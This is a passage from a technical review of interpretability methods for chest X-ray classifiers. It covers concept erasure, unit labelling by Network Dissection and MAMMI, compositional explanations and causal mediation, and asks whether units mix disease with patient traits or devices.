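After the erasure, the linear probes could no longer recover most of the patient information. They still recovered a little, possibly because the erasure used single films while the probes used patient averages. The neural network recovered sex from RAD-DINO almost perfectly, so "erased" here means only that linear probes can no longer recover most of the information.

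Askari and Golnari then retrained disease classifiers on the erased embeddings and measured underdiagnosis, the rate at which a classifier marks films with disease as "No Finding". Before erasure, the rate for patients under 40 was 0.167 higher than for the largest age group with BiomedCLIP and 0.136 higher with RAD-DINO. Erasure cut those gaps to 0.054 and 0.101. The gap for patients aged 40 to 60 also narrowed, from 0.086 to 0.035 with BiomedCLIP and from 0.069 to 0.051 with RAD-DINO. For patients of 80 and over, the BiomedCLIP rate went from 0.027 below that of the largest age group to 0.035 above it. The gap between Black and White patients roughly halved with BiomedCLIP, but the uncertainty was too large to establish a real change. Overall AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.02. Erasure did not change how easily an attacker can tell who was in the training set, which the study also examined. The uncertainty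 ranges are based on only three training runs.

Erasing age information can narrow the gap between age groups even if no disease unit also responds to age, so a narrower gap doesn't show that the classifier relied on units that mix the two. Mottez and colleagues counted effusion on 43.7% of CheXpert films from older patients and 37.4% of films from younger ones. Suppose one unit outputs 1 on films with effusion and 0 on the rest, and a second unit encodes only whether the patient is old or young. The effusion unit's average output is then 0.063 higher in older patients. LEACE removes that difference by lowering the unit's output for every older patient and raising it for every younger one. The final layer therefore receives a slightly stronger effusion signal for younger patients, which should make the classifier less likely to label them healthy. This matches the direction of the results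 at both ends of the age range.

### What a linear classifier uses

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether classifiers use patient characteristics, on 230,697 frontal films from MIMIC-CXR. They removed 24 patient attributes, including 20 illnesses from hospital billing codes, one at a time from the embeddings of six models. For sex, this amounts to subtracting the average embedding for women from the embedding of every woman's film, and the average for men from that of every man's. They then retrained a linear classifier for each of ten findings and recorded how much its AUC fell.

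| Attribute | How well a probe reads it (AUC) | Average fall in AUC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to read but made almost no difference. Age, also easy to read, produced a fall of 0.012. The strength of the association between attribute and finding in the dataset, measured by the odds ratio, predicted the fall and explained about half of the variation. This fits the earlier argument that a classifier's response to a signal grows with the signal's covariance with the label. The ranking of attributes was nearly the same in all six models, four of which had trained only on everyday photographs, so it seems to reflect the patients and the labels more than the peculiarities of any one network.

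The heart failure figure needs careful interpretation. The label comes from billing codes, but two signs of heart failure, an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, are visible on a film and are among the ten findings. Removing "heart failure" therefore removes part of the evidence for those findings. Kim and colleagues accordingly describe their measure as an association and make no causal claim. The measure also covers only linear use, because a neural network could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 after the subtraction.

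When Kim and colleagues removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together, the classifiers' AUC fell by 0.026, but the AUC gaps between the sexes and between age groups didn't narrow on average. This result is compatible with the narrower gaps in underdiagnosis, because AUC within a group depends only on how that group's films rank against each other. Raising the scores of all younger patients by the same amount doesn't change their ranking, but it can move some of them above a fixed cut-off for disease. The studies also used films from different hospitals and removed different attributes.

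### A "wiring" direction

A layer can also encode medical devices and traces of how a film was made. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such concepts without choosing them in advance. They tested OpenFlamingo-4B, a general-purpose model that takes images and text and produces text. They prompted it to label each of 400 CheXpert films, 200 normal and 200 abnormal, as normal or abnormal.

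A separate image-and-text model scores how well each of about 10,000 English words matches each film. For each word, a linear regression finds the direction in OpenFlamingo's last decoder layer that best predicts those scores. These two steps amount to a probe with machine-made labels. The method then calculates how OpenFlamingo's probability of answering "abnormal" would change if its activations moved slightly along that direction. The researchers repeated the procedure with 25 random splits of the films and kept the words whose effect was statistically reliable.

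One of the words most strongly linked to "abnormal" was "wiring". The films that best matched "wiring" showed ECG leads, pacemaker wires and, in one case, a pump that assists the heart. Janizek and colleagues call this an obvious shortcut, because such equipment shows that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

This is better evidence than a probe's AUC that the model uses the information, because it concerns the model's answer. In tests on artificial images, where the researchers knew what the model relied on, the method correctly identified the direction of a misleading feature's effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that only correlated features with outputs. The first method failed on features defined by position in the image.

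The label "wiring" is less certain. Patients with wires tend to be sicker, so a direction fitted to "wiring" scores may also contain signs of disease, and those signs could be why moving along it raises "abnormal". In the same study's work on skin photographs, a direction named after a type of skin bleeding matched the purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions. The researchers confirmed the effect by adding purple dots to images, but they report no similar edit for the chest films. The "wiring" direction also spans a whole layer of a language decoder, so it doesn't identify a unit.

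### From a layer to a unit

All the linear methods above can add and subtract units freely, so they can't detect a polysemantic unit. For example, two small layers can carry the same two facts about a film, effusion and older age. In one layer, each fact has its own unit. In the other, unit 1 is effusion plus age, and unit 2 is effusion minus age, plus a constant of 1.

| Film | Separate units: 1, 2 | Mixed units: 1, 2 |
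|---|---|---|
| Younger patient, no effusion | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Older patient, no effusion | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Younger patient, effusion | 1, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Older patient, effusion | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |

Unit 1 of the mixed layer rises from 0 to 1 for either fact alone, so it is polysemantic by definition. A probe still recovers age perfectly from both layers. In the mixed layer, it computes (unit 1 − unit 2 + 1) / 2. LEACE leaves the same information behind in both layers, and a retrained linear classifier can make the same predictions from either. PCA also finds corresponding modes, because the mixed layer is a rotated, stretched and shifted copy of the other. An AUC of 1.00 for sex in RAD-DINO is therefore equally compatible with 768 mixed coordinates and with one coordinate devoted to sex.

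Separating the cases requires making the matched comparisons described earlier for one unit at a time. Two of the studies on demographic information do part of this. In *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings*, Santos, Marzullo and colleagues (2025) probed two foundation models for age, sex, ethnicity and type of insurance, and identified coordinates of the embedding associated with those predictions. Altering or removing these coordinates had minimal effect on task performance. They may carry little information about disease, or other coordinates may carry the same disease information and make up for the loss. A coordinate may also help to predict sex by cancelling something else, like the fluid unit in the earlier example.

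Mottez and colleagues examined the five coordinates of the DenseNet-121 embedding that mattered most for cardiomegaly. They used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each input, to check whether each coordinate pushed the prediction the same way in different groups. Coordinate 773 did so across sex, age and race. Coordinate 950 reversed direction on all three characteristics, and the other three coordinates reversed on one or two. The researchers take this as a sign that the model uses coordinate 950 differently depending on the patient.

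Other explanations are possible. In a linear final layer like CheXNet's, a unit has the same cardiomegaly weight for every patient, so higher activity can't raise the cardiomegaly score in men and lower it in women. A reversal would have to come from differences in the groups' average activity, or from a nonlinear classifier in which one coordinate's effect depends on the others. Average activity can differ between groups even for a unit that responds only to heart size, since cardiomegaly appears on 18.3% of the CheXpert films from Black patients and 11.5% of those from White patients. Showing that coordinate 950 itself responds to race, sex or age would require comparing its activity across those groups in patients whose hearts are the same size.

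## Labelling units with image masks and with text

Comparing coordinate 950 across groups requires first choosing race, sex or age as the concept to test. When nobody knows what a unit responds to, researchers have to start from the unit and look for a name. On chest films they have mainly done this in two ways. They compare where the unit is active with regions that people have marked on the films, or they collect the films that activate the unit most and use an image-and-text model to find words that fit them. With either method, researchers often keep only the best-matching name, so a mixed unit can appear to respond to a single concept.

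### Network Dissection on a DenseNet-121

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored how well each unit outlined each of 1,197 concepts in a collection of annotated photographs. In *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*, Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues (2021) applied the method to several DenseNet-121s trained on chest X-rays.

They run all the annotated films through the model and find the threshold *T<sub>k</sub>* that unit *k* exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, counted over every film. They then enlarge the unit's map to the size of the film by bilinear interpolation, which fills in values smoothly between the grid points, and keep the area that reaches *T<sub>k</sub>*. That area is the active region *M<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) on film *x*. The annotated region *L<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) for concept *c* comes from one of two sources: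 boxes around eight pathologies in ChestX-ray8, or outlines of pathologies, lung parts and apparatus in a COVID-19 dataset. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two regions share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums run over the films that contain concept *c*. Khakzar and colleagues call a unit a detector of the concept if the score reaches 0.04, a threshold they took from Bau and colleagues.

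A made-up set of 20 films illustrates what such a score means. Each film is divided into 49 cells, as in the last block of a DenseNet-121, and for simplicity the active regions are whole cells. Films 1 to 3 show consolidation (lung whose air spaces have filled with fluid or pus) and a normal heart. Films 4 to 6 show an enlarged heart and clear lungs. The unit is active in 5 of the 980 cells, or about 0.5%, all in films 1 to 6.

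| Film | Annotated concept | Annotated cells | Active cells | Shared cells | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consolidation | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | Consolidation | 9 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | Consolidation | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | Enlarged heart | 12 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 5 | Enlarged heart | 12 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 6 | Enlarged heart | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The IoU is 2/24 (0.083) for consolidation and 2/36 (0.056) for the enlarged heart. Both exceed the threshold, and each concept activates the unit without the other, so on this evidence the unit is polysemantic. Bau and colleagues note that one unit can detect several concepts, but their analysis keeps only the top-ranked label, so they would label this unit a consolidation detector.

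The score of 0.083 is also a loose match, since the unit covers only 2 of the 23 cells of consolidation. The method is partly responsible for such low scores. If a structure fills an eighth of every film, a unit active only inside it covers about 0.5% of the total area, so its IoU can't go much above 0.005/0.125 = 0.04. A much higher threshold would rule out large organs altogether, but a threshold of 0.04 lets in units that respond to something near the structure rather than the structure itself.

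The chest version has more lenient scoring than the original in one respect. Khakzar and colleagues count only films that contain the concept, so activity on other films never enlarges the union. Bau and colleagues also count images that lack the concept, as long as they carry some label of the same category, such as another object. In the example, counting all six films lowers the consolidation score only from 0.083 to 0.077, because the annotated regions are much bigger than the active ones. In both versions, responding to something else as well does not lower a unit's score much.

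### 65 detectors or 100

Khakzar and colleagues compared two classifiers trained on CheXpert. One used plain cross-entropy loss. The other multiplied the loss on positive films by the ratio of negatives to positives, so that rare findings counted more. About 2.7% of films are positive for pneumonia (the paper prints "0.027%", apparently a fraction with a percent sign added), so the weighting would make a missed pneumonia count about 36 times as much.

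The plain model had 65 concept detectors and the weighted model had 100. The number of consolidation detectors tripled, and pneumonia detectors also increased sharply. Yet neither the AUC nor the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, improved. The plain model may have held much the same information in combinations of units that matched no single annotation. The paper doesn't report repeated training runs, so part of the difference could also be due to chance. The count includes every unit that passes a low threshold for at least one concept, so a unit that passes it for two concepts still counts as a detector.

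The same study also tracked detectors during training, in different models that predicted how severe COVID-19 looked in each of six lung regions, using the BrixIA dataset. As training went on, detectors of consolidation and of ground-glass opacity (a faint haze in the lung) became more common, and detectors of less relevant concepts, such as the left lung, became rarer. These counts don't show whether anatomy units turned into disease units, because they don't follow individual units and a small change in score can change a unit's label. For example, a unit that scores 0.06 for the left lung and 0.05 for consolidation is labelled as anatomy. If its consolidation score rises to 0.07, it is labelled as pathology, even if it responds to the lung exactly as before.

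Bau and colleagues tested photograph models in two ways that Khakzar and colleagues don't report for chest films. First, people judged whether a label described the image patches that most activated a unit. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older, much shallower network, they accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by humans for units that people had already found interpretable. Second, Bau and colleagues rotated the layer's axes at random, which preserves all the information, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The units in that network therefore match nameable concepts far better than arbitrary directions do. Without a similar test on a chest model, it is hard to say how many of the 65 or 100 detectors a random rotation would also produce.

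### Names taken from radiology reports

Few chest X-rays come with regions marked by hand. *Mask-Free Neuron Concept Annotation for Interpreting Neural Networks in Medical Domain* (Kim, Ahn and Kim, 2024) presents MAMMI, a method that labels units without such markings, and applies it to a DenseNet-121 trained on ChestX-ray14.

MAMMI first selects films that strongly activate a unit. The selection adapts to the unit, because some findings are far more common than others, and a fixed number of films would suit a common finding better than a rare one. The candidate names are 1,361 nouns that a text-processing library extracted from MIMIC-CXR reports. The vision-language model MedCLIP then scores the similarity between the selected films and each noun. If *s<sub>c</sub>* is the score of noun *c*, the method keeps every noun with

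$$s_c \ge 0.95\,\max_{c'} s_{c'}$$

Because of this rule, MAMMI can give a unit more than one name, which few methods in this area can do. It gave more than one name to 361 of the 1,024 units (35.2%) in the layer before the output.

That figure is not a count of polysemantic units. A list of report nouns is full of near-synonyms, so a unit that responds only to white patches in the lung could easily get both "opacity" and "consolidation" as labels. The rule can also drop a real second concept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a noun scores 0.30 on films that show its concept and 0.20 on films that don't. If 70% of a unit's films show only consolidation and 30% show only a pacemaker, "consolidation" averages 0.27 and "pacemaker" 0.23. The cut-off is 0.2565, so the rule drops "pacemaker". With these scores, it keeps the less common concept only if at least 44% of the unit's films show it.

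Kim, Ahn and Kim evaluated the names against ground-truth labels, using two text-embedding models, CLIP and mpnet, to measure similarity in meaning. They also reported F1 scores and hit rates. MAMMI did better than Khakzar and colleagues' version of Network Dissection, including when both used the same set of concepts. When a reviewer doubted that comparisons with different concept sets were fair, Kim, Ahn and Kim replied that Network Dissection had the easier task, because it chose from a shorter list that contained the right answers.

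A more serious objection in the published reviews is that a constant in the film-selection step was tuned to maximise one of the similarity scores later used as evidence of success. These scores also require a correct name for comparison. An output has one because training ties it to a disease, but nobody knows the correct name for a hidden unit. One reviewer concluded that it is "hard to validate whether the model is wrong or the explanation is wrong". Another objected to attaching individual concepts to units at all, since a unit in a deep layer may represent several. The reply was that units can receive several nouns. This is true, but it doesn't show that the extra nouns correspond to extra responses.

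### Units 626 and 751

Two units in the case study received conflicting names. MAMMI labelled unit 626 "consolidation" and unit 751 "atelectasis". Network Dissection labelled both "cardiomediastinum", meaning the heart and the central part of the chest around it. Two other labelling methods gave different names from these.

The units may really be mixed. If unit 626 responds to both consolidation and a widened mediastinum, MAMMI could have detected the first response and Network Dissection the second.

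But a pure unit could also get both names. Part of the left lung lies behind the heart on a frontal film, and consolidation and collapse are both common there. A unit that responds only to disease in that spot is active inside the outline of the heart. Network Dissection's threshold is so low that it could label this unit "cardiomediastinum" even though the unit does not respond to the heart. MAMMI can make the opposite mistake. It matches nouns to films and not to the active region, so if the patients with the largest hearts also tend to have fluid or collapse in the lungs, it could label a unit that responds to the edge of the heart "consolidation" or "atelectasis".

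Disagreement between two methods about a unit's name is weak evidence of mixing. Suppose each method correctly names 71% of the units that respond to a single thing, the acceptance rate in Bau and colleagues' best layer, and that their errors are independent. Both methods would then be right for only about half of these units (0.71 × 0.71), and they would give conflicting names to many of the rest.

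Wrong labels seem the safer explanation here. Network Dissection named both units after the same large central region, which is suspicious. Khakzar and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model only to separate healthy films from unhealthy ones, without weighting the loss. The model had few detectors, and most were for cardiomegaly or the cardiomediastinum. They took this to mean that heart size is an easy signal to learn. That may be right, but a unit's activity can also easily overlap a large region in the middle of every film by chance. Settling the matter for unit 626 would require measuring its activity on films with consolidation high in the lung and a normal heart, and on films with a wide mediastinum and clear lungs.

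### Concepts that have no mask and no noun

A labelling method can only return names on its list. Bau and colleagues, who had 1,197 concepts, warn that a unit will score poorly if it matches a concept missing from their dataset. Khakzar and colleagues count 14 concepts. Their outlines include apparatus, so a unit that responds to devices could at least get a device label. A patient's age or sex can't be outlined, and radiologists rarely use nouns for either when they describe a film.

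A unit that responds to such a feature may go unlabelled or get a disease label. Breast tissue casts a shadow over the lower lungs, where effusion and consolidation are common. A unit that responds to that shadow could overlap enough disease boxes to pass the 0.04 threshold, and researchers would then record a sex-related unit as a pathology detector. An age-related unit that responds to calcium in the aorta might likewise become another unit labelled "cardiomediastinum".

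MAMMI's list can include nouns for devices, since reports mention them often. But each concept is a single word, so "tube" could mean a chest drain or a breathing tube, and only the drain points to pneumothorax. MedCLIP may also confuse drains with pneumothorax, as the probes of Pedersen and colleagues suggested. If the same bias affects how it matches films with words, MAMMI could label a unit that responds only to drains "pneumothorax". Readers could not then tell from the label whether the shortcut was in the classifier or in MedCLIP.

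### Keeping the runners-up

The simplest remedy is to publish every score above the threshold. For the invented unit in the table, that would mean listing consolidation at 0.083 and the enlarged heart at 0.056. Such a list identifies candidates for mixing but does not prove it, because two concepts that share a location or appear on the same films will both score above the threshold. Publishing the list takes almost no extra work, since the method already computes all the scores before it keeps only the highest.

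Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, search for a logical formula to describe each unit. They begin with single concepts, join them with AND, OR and NOT, measure each combination's IoU, keep the ten best and extend those again. In principle, the three kinds of unit defined at the start would get different formulas. "Effusion OR pacemaker" suggests a polysemantic unit, and "cardiomegaly AND edema" suggests a conjunctive one. A confounded unit that responds only to drains should get "drain", if the drains have been outlined in the images.

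Mu and Andreas tested the method on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise scenes in photographs. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. For example, Network Dissection had labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, while the longer formula listed pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, and had an IoU of 0.17. They also read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged 31% of those units to be polysemantic, meaning that at least some of their concepts were unrelated.

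The other 69% show that an OR in a unit's formula does not always mean the unit mixes concepts. For example, one formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", three seemingly unrelated things that all have vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. A chest unit labelled "consolidation OR atelectasis OR edema" might be a similar case, since all three can make part of the lung whiter.

Formulas can also miss real mixing, for an arithmetical reason that matters on chest films. Suppose that the best single label has a score of IoU<sub>A</sub>. A second concept *B* has annotated area *m<sub>B</sub>*, of which the unit covers *i<sub>B</sub>*, and the two concepts never overlap. Adding "OR *B*" increases the intersection by *i<sub>B</sub>* and the union by *m<sub>B</sub>* − *i<sub>B</sub>*, so the score rises only if

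$$\frac{i_B}{m_B - i_B} > \mathrm{IoU}_A$$

For the invented unit, with all six films counted, consolidation alone scores 0.077. Adding the enlarged heart gives 2/34 on the left, or 0.059, and the combined score falls to 0.067, so the search would stop at "consolidation". If the heart regions covered 8 cells each instead of 12, the combined formula would score 0.083 and the search would choose it, even though the unit's behaviour would be the same. A second concept enters the formula only if the unit covers it about as completely as the first, and chest concepts differ greatly in size. A unit that responds to both pacemakers and large effusions might well get only the formula "pacemaker", although a plain list of scores can still show both concepts.

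The top-0.5% threshold also hides mixing that involves weaker activations. If a unit responds to consolidation at full strength and to pacemakers at half strength, the pacemakers may never reach the threshold, but the weaker response still contributes to the prediction. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides each unit's activations into ranges and finds a formula for each one. In photograph models, about 85% of units responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found using only the strongest activations. The larger figure should be treated with some caution because the formulas for weak activations were often lists of colours, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and untrained networks produced the same kind of formula at every activation level.

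All these results come from photographs with dense annotations. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces the step-by-step search with one that is certain to find the best formula, but it still describes formulas as capturing such mixing only partially. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) addresses the dependence on human-annotated datasets and fixed lists of concepts. The supply of masks for chest films has improved a good deal since 2021. *RadGenome-Anatomy* (2026) provides them for 210 anatomical structures, so a search could now distinguish many more locations than "left lung" and "cardiomediastinum". Masks for devices would be more useful for detecting the mixtures that worry radiologists, though there would still be no masks for age and sex.

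### Newer labelling methods

*SAND* (Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. It uses the unit's own map to mask each image so that the active region stands out, then searches for text that describes what is left. This should prevent some of the errors that come from describing the whole film. The paper tests the method on a ResNet-50 (another convolutional network) trained on chest X-rays, with descriptions drawn from dataset labels and from a language model's list of signs for 14 diseases. Some of the resulting labels made sense. For example, units 474 and 1320, which strongly influence the cardiomegaly output, both received the label "enlarged heart silhouette".

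Unit 331 strongly drives the atelectasis output, but its label is "visualization of abdominal contents in chest", which Srinivas and colleagues consider unrelated to atelectasis. The unit may be mixed, or it may detect a real sign of atelectasis that the label describes poorly, because a collapsed lower lung can pull the diaphragm upwards and make the organs beneath it appear higher on the film. As with unit 626, the label alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

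In mammography, *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues, 2025) compares each unit's activity with 763 concepts and assigns the closest one. For two units, it also shows the next four. Unit 451 looks like a breast-implant detector, since four of its top five concepts mention implants and four of its top five images show them. But half of the 84 test images contained implants, so a unit whose activity was unrelated to implants would have at least four implant images in its top five about 18% of the time. The concepts are stronger evidence than the images. A second concept might have been visible in the fifth image, which shows no implant.

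Other recent work on chest films describes features other than the classifier's own units. *Understanding Chest X-Ray Vision Representations with DeViL* (2026) translates an encoder's features into text. *CXR-LanIC* (2025) uses a multimodal language model to name features from a separately trained network, and those features belong under the topic of sparse autoencoders. Researchers have also labelled the kernels of an effusion model by anatomical region, but they started from the regions and looked for matching kernels.

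Newer methods often still give each unit a single label. In *CXR-LanIC*, a model is prompted for the common pattern in the films that activate a feature most, which encourages one answer even when there are two patterns. *NeuronScope* (2026) makes the same criticism of methods for language models, most of which still give each unit one description. An exception is *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), whose method can produce several labels for a polysemantic unit in a model for photographs.

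More labels help only if someone checks them, and the result of the check depends on the score used. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary unit that responds to cats and dogs. Recall, the share of the unit's active images that a label covers, is perfect for "pet" but also for "animal", which is too broad. Intersection over union (IoU) is perfect only for "pet". A vague label like "abnormality" could therefore get high recall on a mixed chest unit and hide the mixing.

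Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, test a label by giving it to a multimodal model with some new images and measuring how well the model predicts which images activate the feature. They tested directions and SAE features, not single units, on faces, tissue slides and satellite images, but the test would also apply to single units in chest X-ray classifiers. If a unit is labelled "consolidation" but half of the films that activate it show only a pacemaker, a model that applied the label perfectly would miss that half. Recall would be 50%, while precision could still be 100%. Low recall with high precision would be a reason to check the missed films for a second concept, although a label that is merely too narrow would produce the same pattern.

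Their results are also evidence against relying on the very strongest activations. A feature for pale tissue staining responded most strongly to empty slides, which are pale but show no tissue. On the tissue slides, labels based on the most extreme examples scored 63.6%, against 69.9% when the examples came from a wider range of activations. The chest X-rays that activate a unit most strongly could be just as unrepresentative, for instance if they are badly exposed or crowded with equipment. This matters for Network Dissection and MAMMI, which both use high activations to name units.

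## Starting from a concept and finding the units that carry it

A search can start with a concept, such as effusion, and look for the units whose activity predicts it, rather than starting with a unit and looking for its name, as a labelling method does. The search uses every film that has a label for the concept, so it can pick up weak responses as well as strong ones. Repeating it for a second concept, such as chest drains, gives a second list, and any unit on both lists may mix the two concepts.

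### Sparse regression on findings from reports

In *Using Causal Analysis for Conceptual Deep Learning Explanation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2021) searched a DenseNet-121 for units that carry concepts from the radiology reports in MIMIC-CXR. Each concept is an observation that radiologists mention when they justify a diagnosis. A program labels the concept 1 if the report describes it as present, 0 if absent, and −1 if the report is uncertain about it or does not mention it.

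For each concept, the method then fits a sparse logistic regression. In its standard form, this minimises

$$-\sum_n \big[y_n\log q_n+(1-y_n)\log(1-q_n)\big]+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|,\qquad q_n=\sigma(a+\beta^\top z_n)$$

where *z<sub>n</sub>* lists the units' activations on film *n* and *y<sub>n</sub>* is the concept's label, 1 or 0. The first part is the ordinary loss of a linear probe. The second part adds a cost for every weight in proportion to its size, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The result, β, is still a direction in the layer, but only a few units contribute to it.

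Suppose the regressions for two concepts each keep 40 of 1,024 units. Two random lists of that length would share one or two units (40 × 40 / 1,024 ≈ 1.6), so an overlap of ten would need an explanation other than chance. Mixing is one possible explanation, and confounding is another. A unit that responds only to drains helps to predict both "tube" and "pneumothorax", so it would appear on both lists without being mixed. A unit can also get a negative weight because it cancels something else, like the fluid unit in the earlier probe for sex. Units with positive weights for both concepts are therefore better candidates for mixing.

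Units can be mixed even when the lists don't overlap. If units 12 and 13 are near copies of each other and both respond to effusion and drains, the penalty favors keeping only one of them in each regression. The regression for effusion may keep unit 12 and the one for drains unit 13, so the lists would have no units in common.

The labels can distort the lists too. Radiologists often write "no pneumothorax" because someone has just inserted a tube or line and the film was taken to check for complications. If a regression used only films whose reports explicitly mention pneumothorax, many of the negative films would show devices, and the weights would partly reflect radiologists' reporting habits.

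### Which units carry the diagnosis

A unit can predict a concept without affecting the diagnosis. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) warn that confounding can make explanations based on correlation misleading. They propose measuring how the model's prediction changes when the concept is added or removed and everything else stays the same. They use a generative model to produce the altered images.

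Singla and colleagues use mediation analysis to look for the cause inside the network. According to *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026), mediation analysis splits an input's effect on an outcome into pathways through intermediate variables, and estimating those pathways from observational data requires strict assumptions. Researchers studying a neural network have an advantage because the intermediate variables are units, whose values they can set directly.

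Let *V* be the activations of the units selected for one concept on a given film, and *R* those of all the other units in the layer. Let *V'* and *R'* be the activations after a change to the film, such as an edit that adds an effusion. The usual quantities are then

$$\text{total effect}=f(V',R')-f(V,R),\qquad \text{effect through the concept's units}=f(V',R)-f(V,R)$$

where *f* is the model's output from that layer onwards. The second quantity shows how much of the change passes through the selected units. Singla and colleagues rank concepts by their causal relevance to the outcome and then summarise the classifier as a shallow decision tree whose branches are concepts.

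A mixed unit can distort such a ranking. In an invented example, the edit raises the effusion score by 2.0 before the sigmoid, with 0.9 passing through unit A, 0.6 through unit B and 0.5 through unit C. The regression has selected A and B for "effusion" and B and C for "tube". The effect is 1.5 through the effusion units and 1.1 through the tube units. These add up to 2.6 instead of 2.0 because unit B is counted twice. "Tube" appears to matter to the diagnosis even though the edit added only fluid. Comparing the sum with the total effect would reveal the double counting, as long as the units' effects are additive and the two lists cover all the units that changed.

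### Five kernels in an effusion classifier

In *Closing the Neural-Symbolic Cycle*, Ngan, Phelan and colleagues (2023) also summarise a classifier as a decision tree, but its branches are single units, which they call kernels. They trained a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, to separate CheXpert films with pleural effusion from films labelled "No Finding". After removing films with artefacts or obstructing devices, they picked 400 for training and 80 for validation, half with effusion in each set. The training also encouraged each class to rely on a few kernels that are rarely but strongly active, so mixing may be less common in this network than in an ordinary one.

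The last convolutional layer has 512 kernels. For each film, Ngan and colleagues add up each kernel's activation over all positions. They count the kernel as true for that film if the total is above its average for the training set, and as false otherwise. An algorithm then builds a decision tree that predicts the network's output from these true-or-false values, called literals, with at most three literals in any rule. One of the rules is that if ET and PA are both false, the film shows effusion.

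The network was 96.2% accurate. The tree reached 94.5% accuracy with only five kernels and gave the same answer as the network on 98.2% of films (its fidelity). A separate model, trained on ChestX-ray14 films, located nine anatomical regions, and the researchers corrected its mistakes by hand. They then named each kernel after the region its active area matched most often. A clinician reviewed the tree, removed three kernels and added two.

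| Kernel | Region | Activity on effusion films | Clinician's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET | Upper mediastinum | Lower | Kept |
| QN | Cardiac silhouette | Higher | Kept |
| PA | None | No visible pattern | Removed |
| EV | Right clavicle | No visible pattern | Removed |
| OT | Right clavicle | No visible pattern | Removed |
| QT | Left hilum | Lower | Added |
| AE | Right hilum | Lower | Added |

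(The mediastinum is the central part of the chest, and the hila are where vessels and airways enter the lungs. The activity column comes from Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024), in *From explanation to intervention*, a follow-up on the same kernels.)

The clinician's tree was 94.8% accurate on the 400 training films, up from 94.5%, a difference of one film. Fidelity fell from 98.2% to 97.0%, or by about five films. The new tree is easier for a doctor to accept, but it describes the network slightly less faithfully. The network still contains PA, EV and OT and can still use them.

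### The cardiac kernel and image texture

To find out what QN responds to, Ngan and colleagues compared its activity with measurements of texture in the region of the heart. The best match was joint entropy. If *p*(*i*, *j*) is the share of neighbouring pixel pairs with grey levels *i* and *j*, joint entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{i,j}p(i,j)\log_2 p(i,j)$$

The entropy is 0 for a perfectly even grey area, which has only one kind of pair, and 2 for an area with four equally common kinds. QN was most active when the entropy was low, that is, when the region looked smooth. This fits a well-known sign of effusion, in which fluid next to the heart hides the heart's border.

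The correlation is less informative than it looks, because half the films show effusion and half do not. QN alone classifies 89.5% of the training films correctly. If entropy separated the two groups equally well, and both measures were normally distributed but unrelated within each group, their correlation over the whole set would still be about −0.6. A correlation among the effusion films alone would be better evidence that QN responds to texture.

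If QN does respond to the blurred border of the heart, it is not polysemantic, because the blurred border is one sign of disease and "cardiac silhouette" only describes where that sign appears.

### Are the clavicle kernels mixed?

EV and OT are harder to explain because the clavicle is at the top of the chest and pleural fluid usually collects at the bottom. Ngan and colleagues suggest in the follow-up that the clavicle region may help show how the patient was positioned for the film. Films taken in bed show the clavicles in a different place. If effusion is more common on those films, EV and OT could be confounded units that respond only to position.

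The region label could also be misleading. A kernel gets the label only if its active area matches the region on more than 70% of the films. A match requires an IoU above 0.7 according to the first paper and 0.5 according to the follow-up, both far stricter than the 0.04 in Network Dissection. Seventy percent of the 400 films is 280, and each class has only 200, so a kernel labelled "clavicle" must be active over the clavicle on at least 80 healthy films and 80 films with effusion. The label describes where the kernel is usually active, but the literal in the tree depends on the total activation over the whole film, so the difference between healthy and sick patients could come from another region. When a patient lies flat, fluid can also spread behind the lung and cast a faint haze as high as the clavicle. A kernel that responds to that haze would detect effusion but be labelled "clavicle".

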